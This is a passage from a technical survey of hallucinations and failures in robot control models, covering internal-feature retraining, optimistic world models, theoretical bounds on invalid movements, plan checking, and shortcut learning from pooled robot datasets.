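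OpenVLA hallucinated in 70% of attempts and $\pi_{0.5}$ in 40%. About four fifths of OpenVLA's failures and nearly two thirds of $\pi_{0.5}$'s included a hallucination. In one in ten attempts, OpenVLA hallucinated but still succeeded.

The team looked inside the models for signs of the error. A transformer uses attention weights to set how much each patch of the image contributes to an action. In the clean successes the team shows, these weights concentrate on the gripper and the target object. In the hallucinated failures, more of the weight falls on the background.

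They also trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the policy's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. Here it used at most 100 of 4,096 features at a time. The team averaged each feature's strength over one region of the image, such as the gripper, and took its peak during each attempt. They then scored how closely the feature went with hallucination:

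$$s^{\text{hall}} = \bar m_{\text{HF}} - \tfrac12\big(\bar m_{\text{CS}} + \bar m_{\text{NF}}\big).$$

The terms are the average peaks in failures with hallucination (HF), clean successes (CS) and failures without hallucination (NF). Some high-scoring features stayed weak in clean successes and became strong around a hallucination.

The SOUL method retrains the policy to weaken five of these features and strengthen five that are associated with success. It penalises the unwanted features on examples from hallucinated failures and rewards the wanted ones on examples from clean successes. The correction is part of the policy's weights, so the autoencoder does not have to run on the robot.

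| | OpenVLA before | OpenVLA after | $\pi_{0.5}$ before | $\pi_{0.5}$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with a hallucination | 70% | 44% | 40% | 22.9% |
| Task success | 26% | 58% | 41.9% | 54.3% |
| Success without hallucination | 16% | 52% | 39.0% | 52.4% |

Lee and colleagues report that, on average across the simulations and a real arm, hallucination fell by 21.7 percentage points and success rose by 22.1. The real-arm test had only 50 attempts in total. If the OpenVLA percentages, which are round numbers, also come from 50 attempts each, the margin of error on that model's 26-point drop is nearly 20 points either way.

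The team also reports that SOUL preserved 89% of good behaviour. That figure averages the share of tasks that still succeeded and the share of individual steps that stayed free of hallucination, so it does not mean that 89% of earlier successes were preserved. Some tasks that succeeded before the retraining failed after it. A cruder method, which trained the policy to avoid the actions it took in hallucinated failures, reduced OpenVLA's success to zero.

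### Do the internal signals cause the error?

The attention and feature findings show an association with errors, which may not be causal. After a missed grasp, the camera shows an empty gripper, so a feature that becomes strong at that moment may be an effect of the error rather than its cause. Unusual lighting could also cause both the weak attention and the miss.

SOUL gives better evidence of cause, because it changes the features and then measures the behaviour. When Lee and colleagues weakened the unwanted features without rewarding the success features, average hallucination in the two simulations still fell from 55.0% to 36.8%, so strengthening the success features cannot account for most of the improvement. But retraining also changes much else in a network, and they do not report the most informative comparison, the same training applied to five randomly chosen features.

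Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, instead altered the camera image by covering the target object with the image's average colour. They measured how much this changed the internal representation of the action at each layer of $\pi_{0.5}$. The effect grew through the early and middle layers and shrank in the last ones. The object's pixels therefore influence the computation, but less so near the output.

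It is less clear whether this fading causes wrong movements. When Zhao and colleagues carried information from earlier layers into the late ones, the success rate rose by an average of only 4.0 percentage points across several models and benchmarks, and $\pi_{0.5}$ did slightly worse on some tests.

### Why do predicted futures show too much success?

World models learn mostly from recordings of successful tasks, and they tend to err by predicting success. In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave a video model a description of a humanoid failing to lift a milk carton, but the model generated a video of the humanoid lifting it cleanly.

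Duan and colleagues compared seven world models with real recordings, in which about 40% of the attempts failed. Each model received the first camera image and the exact actions, and predicted the video. On one robot, the best model scored 97 out of 100 for showing the robot's arms in the right place across all camera views, but only 60 for the physical outcome, such as whether the gripper held the fruit. The outcome score was 73 over the first 30 seconds and fell as the two-minute episodes went on. *PiL-World* (2026) measures this kind of decline by how far a predicted video runs before a judge sees the first obvious hallucination.

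Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, tested whether a model can distinguish failing actions from successful ones. They altered successful demonstrations, for example by opening the gripper too early, and ran the altered actions to see which failed. Cosmos Policy, a world action model that also scores how well an action will turn out, rated 79% of 484 confirmed failures in one LIBERO suite as successes. Its average score was 0.601 for failures and 0.603 for successes, so the score barely distinguished the two.

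Further training on the altered demonstrations, with their true outcomes, cut that 79% to between 30% and 43% across four training runs. In the best run, the share of real successes that the model wrongly classed as failures also rose from 31% to 38%. The team repeated the experiment with another world model and a real robot arm that moved a cup. In the predicted videos for 15 failing actions, human raters saw eight successes before the further training and none after it.

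Better prediction did not reliably improve control. In simulated kitchens, one version of the repair reduced successful drawer openings from 28 to 17 out of 30.

The danger of a hallucinated future depends on how the robot uses it. GR-1 predicts images only during training, so a false video cannot mislead it while it works. A robot that chooses actions by comparing their predicted outcomes is at greater risk. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical case of a robot that loses track of an obstacle it can no longer see. The model predicts a clear path, the planner selects it, and delay leaves the robot too little time to stop.

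Optimistic predictions also distort the results when developers compare policies inside a world model. *GroundedDream* (2026) reports that two world models overestimated success most for the weaker policies, which made the gap between weak and strong policies look smaller than it was.

### Is hallucination inescapable?

In *Are Transformers Truly Foundational for Robotics?*, Marshall and Barron (2024) argue that transformers, the type of network behind most VLAs, will always hallucinate because they learn correlations. They say a transformer produces actions by interpolating and extrapolating from its training examples, which becomes unreliable in situations unlike those examples. They add that it has no model of how the world works, so it cannot reliably check a decision before acting on it. They conclude that people will probably have to supervise such robots remotely, or that the robots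 will have to work apart from people. Both favour designs that draw on insect brains, and Marshall is affiliated with Opteran Technologies, a company that develops such designs.

They offer this as an argument, not a proof, and later work is relevant to its premises. One premise is that a transformer can learn only correlations. Xu and colleagues partly support it with a small result, proving that if the training data contain just one action for each situation, a predictor that ignores the action can fit the outcomes equally well. The result also suggests a remedy, which is to record what different actions do from the same starting point. The team did this and reduced false successes without changing the architecture, so part of the fault lay in the data. Hansen and Wang likewise found physically implausible predictions most often where the training data were sparse, though neither study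 eliminated hallucination.

Soh and Lim trace some action hallucinations to a different cause, the smooth link between the random numbers an action head starts from and the movements it produces. If the head can steer the arm to either side of a jug, some of the numbers between those that send it left and those that send it right must produce a path that hits the jug, and more data will not change that. A diffusion head has this smooth link whether or not it uses a transformer. A model can avoid the problem by first making a discrete choice between left and right, or by always going the same way.

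"Inescapable" could also just mean that the rate of hallucination never reaches zero, as with faults in most machines. Where a robot can work depends more on how often it hallucinates, how that affects people nearby and whether another layer catches the error. Remote supervision would catch mainly slow errors, such as a trip to find a dishwasher that does not exist. Keeping people out of the robot's reach would also prevent injuries from fast errors, but it would rule out most work in homes.

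## Why do generative models produce movements that cannot work?

Better training data would remove some of a robot's impossible movements, but perhaps not all. Soh and Lim prove limits on the reliability of action heads that turn random numbers into movements. The limits apply when the safe movements fall into separate groups, when a task leaves almost no room for error, and when a task takes many steps. The proofs concern idealised models, and experiments suggest that many trained policies do not meet all the conditions the proofs assume.

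### Between left and right

As noted earlier, an arm that can pass a jug on either side must sometimes hit it, because the action head maps random numbers to movements smoothly. If some random numbers send the arm into the jug, nearby ones do too, so the probability of a collision is above zero even if every demonstration was perfect.

Soh and Lim also work out how large that probability must be. Their bound on the rate of action hallucination is

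$$H \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big[\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_i)+\epsilon\big)-p_i\Big]-q, \qquad \epsilon=\frac{W}{L}.$$

- $H$ is the probability that the model outputs a physically invalid movement in this scene.
- $M$ is the number of separate groups of safe movements, here two.
- $p_i$ is the probability that the random numbers lie within a distance $R$ of zero and lead to a movement in group $i$.
- $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal random number is below $x$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse.
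- $W$ is half the width of the forbidden gap between groups.
- $L$ is the smoothness constant, the most that the movement can change when the random numbers change by one unit. It is not the latency, which had the same letter in the formulas on delay.
- $q$ is the probability that the random numbers lie further than $R$ from zero, where the model may be less smooth.

Each term in the sum is the smallest possible probability that the noise falls in a band surrounding the values that lead to one safe group. The band is at least $W/L$ wide, because $L$ limits how fast the movement can cross half the gap as the noise changes.

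If the arm goes left and right equally often and $q$ is small enough to ignore, then $p_1=p_2=(1-H)/2$ and the bound simplifies to

$$H \ge 2\Phi(\epsilon)-1.$$

The right-hand side is the probability that a normal random number falls within $\epsilon$ of zero. Say the jug blocks a strip 10 cm wide, so $W$ is 5 cm, and one unit of noise shifts the path by at most 50 cm. Then $\epsilon=0.1$, and at least 8% of the movements run into the jug. With the same $\epsilon$ and equal shares, the minimum rises to about 12% for four options and just over 15% for eight.

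Soh and Lim tested the prediction on a simple problem in which each action was a point in a plane and the safe actions formed parallel strips separated by forbidden gaps. They trained small flow and diffusion models on safe points only and drew a million samples from each model. The share of forbidden points grew roughly in proportion to the number of strips and also increased with $W/L$. The experiment involved no robot, camera or instruction, so it confirms the geometry but doesn't show how often a VLA would fail.

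### Do real policies meet the conditions?

The bound can be very small if the map from noise to movement is steep anywhere within the distance $R$, because $L$ is the steepest change in that region. A network can change its output gently almost everywhere and still switch sharply from left to right across a narrow band of noise, which is enough to make $L$ large. With $\epsilon=0.001$, the minimum falls to 0.08%. A robot that faced such a choice once a minute could then go about 21 hours between failures of this kind without contradicting the theorem.

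The bound is harder to apply to real action heads because they use more random numbers. In the two-dimensional experiment, only about 1% of the noise lies more than 3 units from zero. An arm that needs 350 random numbers per chunk typically draws noise about 19 units from zero, so $R$ has to be about 21 before $q$ becomes negligible. $L$ then has to bound the steepness over that whole region, and nobody can measure the steepness at every point. Even in two dimensions, Soh and Lim estimated it at 2,048 sampled points, which can miss the steepest one.

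The safe movements also have to be separate, meaning that no continuous series of safe paths connects those passing left of the jug to those passing right. Such a series exists if the arm can lift the gripper over the jug. It exists even if the arm cannot, because the paths can gradually shorten on the left until the arm barely moves, then lengthen on the right, without any of them touching the jug. Noise values between those that produce the left and right paths could therefore make the arm hesitate instead of hitting something.

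Soh and Lim deal with this partly by considering progress as well as safety. They accept that a single small joint movement is often safe in every direction, but point out that the movements still able to reach the goal in time can form separate groups. Longer chunks make this more likely, because a two-second chunk commits the arm to one side of the jug, while a 50 ms action hardly does. When the groups are separate, the theorem guarantees some failures, though not necessarily collisions.

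The theory also assumes that the model perceives the scene perfectly and that each action has one predictable result. A misread image or a slippery glass adds failures that the bound doesn't include. The bound is therefore only a lower limit on a policy's total failure rate.

### What does a robot lose by dropping an option?

A policy that always passes the jug on the left avoids the invalid movements that lie between left and right. Soh and Lim describe the result as a tension between diversity and safety: a smooth model can cover every option and produce some invalid movements between them, or it can drop options and produce fewer. Choosing an option less often also helps. If the arm in the example goes right only 1% of the time, the minimum failure rate falls from 8% to about 0.7%.

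Some policies discard alternative strategies by design. ACT, an earlier policy that outputs chunks of actions, is trained with a random variable that can represent different strategies. *Physical AI* notes that ACT fixes this variable at its average when the robot runs.

Other models lose options that their designers did not mean to remove. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) describes a task in which a robot turns a T-shaped block by pushing it either clockwise or anticlockwise. Both directions were equally common in every batch of training examples, yet in all ten training runs, which differed only in their random seed, the trained Diffusion Policy made almost all its attempts in one direction. The favoured direction varied between runs, so the preference did not arise simply because one direction was easier.

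Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, found much the same in flow policies. They sampled many movements from the policies in scenes where several actions should be equally good, and saw single clusters instead of the separate groups they had expected. They then had the robot execute the average of 64 sampled movements. This average would fail badly if a policy went left half the time and right half the time, but success fell only from 97% to 95% when the robot pushed the T-shaped block, and from 80% to 76% on Tool-Hang, a task with a precise insertion.

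They argue that a camera image or a full set of joint positions is so detailed that two demonstrations rarely start from the same observation. The policy therefore learns to go left in one situation and right in a slightly different one, and the random numbers have little influence on the choice. Plain regression, which outputs one movement with no randomness, can learn this too. In a simulated kitchen, regression policies completed the tasks in as many different orders as flow policies did.

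Dropping an option may therefore do little harm in control, because the robot needs only one movement that works. If a person's hand blocks the left side, the image changes and a good policy responds by going right. Soh and Lim's theorem does not cover one remaining risk. A regression network's output changes continuously with its input, so some images between one that sends the arm left and one that sends it right may send it into the jug.

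Pan and colleagues worked mostly with single tasks and limited numbers of demonstrations. They also fine-tuned $\pi_0$, the predecessor of $\pi_{0.5}$, on 130 LIBERO tasks. Across four sets of these tasks, flow beat regression by at most 4.8 percentage points, and in one set it did worse. They leave open how much real choice between movements there is when a model learns many tasks at once. The training data of a VLA that learns from a million demonstrations by different people and robots could well contain more of this choice than these benchmarks do.

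### Choosing first, then moving

A robot can keep several options without passing through the middle if it first makes a discrete choice. The choice jumps from "left" to "right", so the theorem, which requires continuity, no longer applies. Engineers call an action head that combines such a choice with a continuous movement "hybrid". *Physical AI* describes an early example, Behavior Transformers, which sort the demonstrated actions into a fixed number of bins, predict a bin, and then compute a continuous correction to it.

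In *VFP*, Zhai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a flow policy from several small networks called experts. The policy draws a random code for the scene, a gating network scores the experts for that code, and only the highest-scoring expert generates the movement. In their clearest test, the robot had to reach a goal past obstacles by any of several routes. The diffusion policy took ten refining steps, and the other two policies took one. The times are averages for the benchmark that includes the simulated task.

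| Policy | Simulated success | Real robot | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step flow | 2% | 0 of 10 | 13.1 ms |
| Ten-step diffusion | 89% | 6 of 10 | 56.2 ms |
| VFP | 91% | 8 of 10 | 14.3 ms |

The one-step flow policy often steered straight into the obstacles. Zhai and colleagues attribute this to averaging. Pure noise carries no information about which demonstration to follow, so the network's best single prediction points towards the average of them all. With many small steps, the path can bend towards one route as it forms, but a single full step ends at the average, which lies between the routes.

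The diffusion policy did almost as well as VFP in simulation without making a discrete choice, so a steep map can work nearly as well. The difference between six and eight successes on the real robot could easily be chance. The hybrid's clearer advantage is speed. It is about 42 ms faster per run, and an arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels about 2 cm in that time. Other parts of the design also matter besides the discrete choice. Replacing the experts with one network of similar size reduced performance on the two benchmarks with the most alternative routes, but removing a training term that matches the whole spread of demonstrated movements hurt at least as much.

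*Hybrid Diffusion for Simultaneous Symbolic and Continuous Planning* (Høeg, Vaaler and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence for the role of discreteness itself. Its planner generates a list of symbols, such as "pick up", "block A" and "slot 2", together with the arm's full path. The symbols start out hidden and the path starts as random noise, and the model generates both in parallel so that each can guide the other. Diffuser, the comparison method, generates only the path. The scores in simulation are average rewards, with partial credit when only some blocks are in place.

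| Task | Diffuser | Symbols treated as continuous numbers | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort three blocks | 46% | 42% | 86% |
| Put blocks in any slots | 66% | 61% | 74% |
| Fetch blocks with a hook and stack them | 60% | 64% | 78% |
| Sort three real blocks | 20% | 10% | 70% |

The model in the middle column learned from the same symbols but handled them as continuous quantities, and on average it did no better than Diffuser, so the extra information alone cannot explain the improvement. When the comparison methods failed the sorting task on the real robot, it was mostly because their plans made no sense as a whole. The arm handled the blocks without trouble but left them unsorted. The hybrid failed only because its movements were imprecise. Each method had only ten real trials, and in every test the robot carried out a complete plan without observing the scene again, which is harder than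 normal operation. The hybrid needed about 17% more time per plan than Diffuser.

The drawback is that someone has to label the demonstrations with symbols. *What Makes a Good Symbol for Hybrid Discrete-Continuous Planning?* (2026) notes that existing hybrid planners take their symbols from labels or from simple formulas over measured quantities, and develops a method for inventing them. A useful symbol divides the problem into easier parts. Once the plan specifies that "the bag is being carried", for example, the planner can compute the carrier's path without computing the bag's motion.

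A policy made of several experts is not necessarily hybrid in the relevant sense. Soh and Lim give the example of *Abstracting Robot Manipulation Skills via Mixture-of-Experts Diffusion Policies* (Hao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), whose policy adds the experts' outputs together and selects the active experts based on the robot's state, not the random noise. In any one state, the movement still changes continuously with the noise, so the theorem still applies.

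Models with discrete output can still hallucinate in other ways. OpenVLA picks its actions as separate tokens, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but it hallucinated in 70% of attempts in the SOUL experiments.

### When the tolerance is tight

A robot that grasps a mug from the side can approach from any direction and at a range of heights, but the gripper's distance from the mug, its tilt and the way it faces must be nearly exact. Soh and Lim describe such a grasp with seven numbers. Because the robot can freely vary only the angle around the mug and the height, the valid grasps form a thin sheet in that seven-dimensional space. The action head starts from noise that fills all seven dimensions and has to move it onto the sheet.

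Let $d$ be the number of values in an action, $k$ the number of dimensions in which it can vary freely, and $\delta$ the tolerance, meaning the largest allowed distance from a perfect action. For small tolerances, the chance of success satisfies

$$S \le C\,\delta^{\,d-k}\,p_{\max},$$

where $C$ is a constant that depends on the shape of the sheet and $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability density that the model places near it. For the mug, $d-k=5$. If the tolerance is half as large, the model must be able to reach $2^5=32$ times the density to keep the same guarantee. If it is a tenth as large, the factor is 100,000.

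There are two ways to produce such a density. The model can collapse the noise, so that a large region of it ends up in a tiny region of movements. It can also fold the noise, so that many separate regions lead to the same movement. If it does neither, it hallucinates. To keep the failure rate at or below $\eta$, it needs

$$N\,\sigma^{-d} \ge \frac{1-\eta}{C\,\rho_{\max}}\,\delta^{-(d-k)}.$$

Here $N$ is the largest number of noise points that lead to the same movement, and $\rho_{\max}$ is the highest density of the noise. The measure of collapse, $\sigma$, is the factor by which the map shrinks small distances in the direction it squeezes most. An ideal flow head cannot fold, because each of its steps is reversible, so $N=1$ and it must collapse. For the mug, a tolerance ten times tighter lowers the largest allowed $\sigma$ by a factor of about five.

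Collapse suits this task because random variation in the gripper's tilt has no use. However, some methods improve a policy by searching for better random noise, and Soh and Lim point out that collapse makes the noise a poor space to search. They suggest two ways around the barrier. A designer can describe grasps by angle and height alone, so that every output is valid, or have another controller correct the proposed movement so that it falls within the valid set.

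Refining steps help because they share out the squeezing. If each step shrinks distances to no less than a fraction $\lambda$ of what they were, the number of steps $K$ must satisfy

$$K \ge \frac{(d-k)\ln(1/\delta)+c}{d\,\ln(1/\lambda)},$$

with $c$ collecting the constants. The tolerance appears inside a logarithm, so the cost grows slowly. For the mug, with steps that shrink distances by at most 20%, a tolerance ten times tighter requires about seven more steps. The action head of $\pi_{0.5}$ took 26.3 ms for ten steps in the timings given earlier, or about 2.6 ms each. Seven more would add about 18 ms, during which an arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels nearly 1 cm. Precision gained from extra steps can therefore be lost again if the target is moving.

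The formula gives the minimum number of steps when each step is gentle, but a model can also squeeze harder in each step. The policy in *Decoupling Vision, Language, and Action for Efficient Multi-Task Robot Policies* (2026) learns the average direction over a whole stretch of the refining path, so its head runs only once and, in Soh and Lim's terms, has to do all the squeezing in that run.

They tested the precision result on simulated grasps of this kind, again with small models and no robot. Invalid grasps increased sharply as the tolerance tightened. When the models used more steps, each step squeezed the noise less.

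Pan and colleagues found that flow policies outperformed regression by more than 5% on only a handful of their 28 robot benchmarks, and those tasks demanded high precision. On Tool-Hang, flow succeeded in 78% of attempts and regression in 58%. When the team replaced the human demonstrations with ones from a policy that always acts the same way in the same situation, flow still led by 72% to 64%, so ambiguous demonstrations were not the whole reason for flow's advantage.

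They then built a policy with only two passes, the first to output a rough movement and the second to refine it. In training, the second pass receives a demonstrated movement mixed with a little noise, but the policy uses no randomness while the robot operates. It performed essentially as well as flow with nine steps. Compared with regression, a single pass trained with noise did no better, and two passes trained without noise did worse.

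Soh and Lim see these results as support for their theory, but it does not fully explain them. A regression policy outputs a single movement, so its output has already collapsed as far as possible without any refinement steps. It still missed more often on precise tasks, so the error must come from where it placed the movement rather than from spread. Pan and colleagues suggest that repeated refinement keeps movements plausible when the robot sees something unlike its training data. If they are right, two well-trained steps may often be enough, and precision need not take much time.

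### When the task is long

Small risks add up over a long task. At every step, the robot has to choose an action that is physically valid and leaves the goal within reach in the time remaining. If $\gamma$ is the highest probability of choosing such an action at any step, the chance of completing $n$ steps is at most

$$P(\text{success}) \le \gamma^{\,n}.$$

A robot that chooses well at 99% of steps completes a 100-step task at most 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step it succeeds at most 90% of the time, and it needs about 99.95% per step to succeed in 95% of attempts. Failures from separate options and tight tolerances compound in the same way. If a robot had to pass ten jugs, with the 8% failure rate from the earlier example at each one, it would succeed at most 43% of the time.

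For the 99% figure, a step counts as a failure only if it puts the goal out of reach, so slips the robot can recover from are excluded. Dropping a glass is not a failure if the arm can still pick it up in time, but it is if the glass breaks. Robots that can retry, and have time to, are therefore less exposed to this limit than their error rate suggests.

Action chunks reduce the number of decisions but make each one harder. If the robot carries out 100 actions in chunks of five, it makes 20 decisions instead of 100, and with a 99% chance that each decision is good, the limit rises from 37% to 82%. But each chunk has to stay valid for longer without a new image. If this lowers the chance of a good chunk to 95%, the limit falls to 36%, slightly below the limit without chunks. Soh and Lim expect an intermediate chunk length to work best.

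### Can the robot try several plans and check them?

An obvious remedy is to generate several candidate plans, run a checker on each and carry out the first one that passes. The checker might be a simulator, a world model or another network. It will sometimes pass a bad plan, and every additional candidate is another opportunity for that mistake. If the checker passes a bad plan with probability at most $f$ and the robot tries at most $m$ candidates, then

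$$P(\text{the robot accepts a bad plan}) \le m f.$$

If a checker wrongly passes 1% of bad plans, the robot can try at most five candidates and still guarantee a risk of at most 5%. If none passes, it has to stop or ask for help.

This formula can certify at most five candidates, but a sixth isn't necessarily unsafe. When good plans are common, the search usually finds one before the checker makes a mistake. The table shows this for a policy with a 99% chance of a good action at each step. It assumes that the checker never rejects a good plan and passes bad ones exactly 1% of the time.

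| Steps in the task | Candidates that would work | No plan accepted after five candidates | Accepted plans that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 10% | 1.7% |
| 200 | 13% | 46% | 6% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 92% | 60% |

For the 100-step task, the robot could keep trying indefinitely and only 1.7% of the plans the checker accepted would be bad. For the 500-step task, good plans are so rare that most of the plans the checker accepts are bad. More computing time only helps the robot find a plan that passes sooner, and that plan is probably still bad.

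The 1% error rate is also a demanding requirement, because Soh and Lim assume that it holds for every bad plan, whatever the robot has tried before. A learned checker is more likely to have blind spots, types of bad plan that it passes every time. Its error rate might average 1% across all bad plans, but a search that adapts to the checker's scores can drift towards the blind spots. Current world models are far from achieving even a 1% average. In the tests described earlier, Cosmos Policy rated 79% of confirmed failures as successes, and still at least 30% after further training. At either rate, the formula does not allow even one candidate to be checked within a 5% risk limit.

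Soh and Lim show that the number of candidate plans a search needs for a long task depends on how it uses the checker's answers. The number grows exponentially with the number of steps if the search only accepts or rejects complete plans, but it can grow in proportion to the steps if each answer rules out a whole family of bad plans. For example, a robot that finds a drawer locked can discard every plan that requires opening it. Discarding half of the remaining bad plans in each of eight rounds, without losing any good ones, would raise the share of good plans in the 500-step task from 0.7% to over 60%.

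Checking at intermediate points has a similar effect. Suppose the robot divides the 500 steps into five parts of 100 and checks a plan for each part just before carrying it out. It then needs an average of about 13 candidates in total, and the risk of accepting at least one bad part is about 8% instead of 60%. This works only if the checker is as reliable on parts as on whole plans, and if finishing one part well doesn't leave the robot badly placed for the next.

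The control loop leaves little time to generate and check several candidates. One run of $\pi_{0.5}$ takes about 51 ms on a fast graphics card, so generating five candidates in a row takes longer than the 250 ms a robot needs to carry out five actions. A graphics card can generate several candidates at once, but checking them also takes time. This kind of search therefore suits a planner that runs once per stage of a task better than a policy that must produce a new chunk several times a second.

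## How do false patterns in training data lead to wrong movements?

A policy can move a robot wrongly because its training recordings contain a misleading pattern. Suppose the camera was on the left of the table in every demonstration of picking up a glass, and on the right in every demonstration of picking up a plate. A policy could reproduce all of them by choosing the object from the camera angle, without using the instruction. In a home with a camera on the left, it would reach for the glass even when someone asks for the plate.

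In shortcut learning, a policy relies on a feature that accompanies the right action in the training data but does not determine it. This is one form of data bias, which also includes gaps, such as recordings without people. Shortcuts usually arise by accident, but someone who can alter the training data could plant one.

### How pooling datasets creates a shortcut

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, divide what a robot observes into relevant factors $u$, such as the instruction and the object's position, and irrelevant factors $v$, such as the camera angle and the background. Only $u$ determines the right action. A policy has learned a shortcut if a change in $v$ alone changes what it does. It can learn one whenever the training data link the two, that is, when

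$$p_{\text{train}}(u,v) \ne p_{\text{train}}(u)\,p_{\text{train}}(v).$$

Robot datasets easily produce false patterns. A laboratory typically records a few tasks at one table, with cameras that rarely move. Within those recordings, the camera angle may be unrelated to the task. But once a developer pools them with another laboratory's recordings, a model can infer from the angle which laboratory a recording came from, and therefore which tasks are likely.

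Xing and colleagues measure the strength of the link with normalised mutual information:

$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}.$$

The entropy $H$ measures a factor's variety in bits, so a factor with 16 equally common values has 4 bits. The mutual information $I$ is the number of bits learned about one factor from knowing the other. The ratio is 0 if the factors are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other.

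Take two equally large datasets that have no tasks and no camera angles in common, and assume that task and angle are unrelated within each. The angle then reveals which of the two datasets a recording belongs to, so $I$ is 1 bit. Pooling also adds one bit of variety to each factor:

$$H(u) = \tfrac12\big[H(u_1)+H(u_2)\big]+1,$$

and likewise for $v$. Substituting these values gives

$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{4}{C+4}, \qquad C = H(u_1)+H(u_2)+H(v_1)+H(v_2).$$

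| Each dataset contains, in equal shares | $C$ (bits) | Normalised mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 task, 1 camera angle | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 tasks, 2 camera angles | 4 | 0.5 |
| 16 tasks, 16 camera angles | 16 | 0.2 |

In the top row, the camera angle alone determines the task. In the bottom row, the angle still rules out half the tasks, but the policy needs the instruction to choose among the remaining 16.

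A low value does not guarantee that the shortcut is gone, because it also matters which factor varies. If each laboratory recorded a single task from 256 angles, $C$ would also be 16 and the measure 0.2, but the angle would still determine the task completely.

Xing and colleagues also give an upper bound on normalised mutual information for datasets that overlap, which falls to zero when every task and angle appears in both. The bound does not hold in general, because it depends only on which values the datasets share, not on how common each value is. Suppose two laboratories both record glasses and plates from both sides. In one, 99% of recordings show glasses and 99% come from the left. In the other, 99% show plates and 99% come from the right. The bound is zero, but the normalised mutual information of the pooled data is about 0.86, so a few crossover recordings may not be enough to break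 a strong pattern.

Xing and colleagues use a simple linear model to explain why a policy might prefer the camera angle even though the instruction predicts the action at least as well in the training data. At the start of training, the weight on each factor grows in proportion to how strongly it varies together with the action. If the camera angles of two datasets are ten times as far apart, the weight on the angle grows about ten times as fast. Images from different robot datasets differ more than their instructions do, so the team expects policies to learn from the images first. They have not shown that the argument applies to large networks.

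### How uniform are the recordings?

The team examined 27 of the datasets that make up Open X-Embodiment, which developers have used to train many VLAs. They measured how often two random opening camera frames from different recordings look alike. Every dataset was much less varied than the image collections used to train vision models. Even DROID, a newer dataset designed for variety, was several orders of magnitude less varied than those collections.

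The datasets also have little in common. Of 182,158 task descriptions, only 165 appear in more than one dataset. This count somewhat overstates the separation because laboratories word similar tasks differently, but the images also form separate clusters. Some individual datasets contain shortcuts too. In one from Berkeley, the background changed as people moved around the laboratory, and these changes coincided with changes of task.

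### What happens when the pattern breaks?

Xing and colleagues gave three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment the instruction "put the spoon on the towel" in a simulator. All three consistently went for a coke can instead. The spoon task and the coke can come from different datasets in the collection. The result is consistent with the policies having learned a shortcut, choosing the task that usually goes with the look of the scene instead of following the instruction, though the team did not identify which visual feature was responsible.

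They then deliberately trained $\pi_0$ to use a shortcut on a real arm. The training data had 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, filmed by the left camera, and 20 of putting a snack bag on a plate, filmed by the right camera. Both bags were always on the table. After training, $\pi_0$ tended to pick up the bag paired with the camera in use, whatever the instruction. The team tested two remedies in a similar setup. Human judges scored each attempt from 0 (the arm tried to follow the instruction) to 1 (it clearly followed the shortcut).

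| Training data for $\pi_0$ | Shortcut score | Success with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one camera each | 0.6 | 20% |
| The same, plus a third object filmed by both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| The same two objects, plus generated images from the other camera's position | 0.15 | 55% |

The policy learned from the recordings of the third object that the same instruction can go with either view, and this carried over to the original two objects without new recordings of them. The team ran only about ten trials per condition, so the difference between the two remedies is uncertain.

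In LIBERO simulations, where the pattern could be varied more systematically, the team paired one range of camera angles with one set of bowl positions and another range with another set, then swapped the pairings for the test. Diffusion Policy, $\pi_0$ and MiniVLA, a small relative of OpenVLA, all failed completely when the ranges were narrow and far apart. They had some successes when the ranges were wider or closer together. The policies stopped following the shortcut before they began to succeed, so a policy can improve while its success rate is still zero.

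### How well do policies cope with a changed scene?

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed LIBERO tasks in seven ways: they moved the camera, started the arm in a different pose, reworded the instruction, changed the lighting, changed the background, added image noise, and moved or added objects. Some of these changes cut policies' success rates from about 95% to below 30%. For $\pi_0$, success fell from 94.2% to 15.8% when the camera moved and to 6.6% when the arm started in a different pose. Not all the changes were small, since the camera could end up twice as far away.

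A fall in success alone does not prove that a policy uses a shortcut, because a new camera angle can also make a task harder. Fei and colleagues found more direct evidence by changing the instruction. When they left it blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on a set of tasks in which the robot picks up various objects, and its success fell substantially only on long tasks. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup in the same scene, success dropped almost to zero, and policies tended to fetch the original object. The policies had therefore scored well with reworded instructions largely because they ignored the instructions.

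The policies also relied on where objects had been during training. Several performed well with extra objects on the table but failed much more often when the target had moved. Fei and colleagues conclude that these policies had memorised positions. The policies still used camera images, because blacking out all the cameras reduced success to nearly zero. A camera on the robot's wrist helped. When the outside camera was moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7% of tasks with a wrist camera and 16.8% without one.

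When tested with two changes at once, OpenVLA-OFT did worse than the changes' separate effects would predict. This matters in homes, where the lighting, the layout and the robot's position may all differ from the training data.

Models from 2026 do better. *SimpleMemVLA* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests a VLA that keeps up to a minute of video as memory. *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a version of the VLA ABot-M0, and *ΔWAM* (2026) presents a world action model of the same name. The table gives success rates in percent.

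| Model | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere | Instruction reworded | Objects moved or added | All seven changes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$ | 13.8 | 6.0 | 58.8 | 68.9 | 53.6 | Fei and colleagues |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56.4 | 31.9 | 79.5 | 74.2 | 69.6 | Fei and colleagues |
| SimpleMemVLA | 76.9 | 68.4 | 68.6 | 78.0 | 78.4 | Yin and colleagues |
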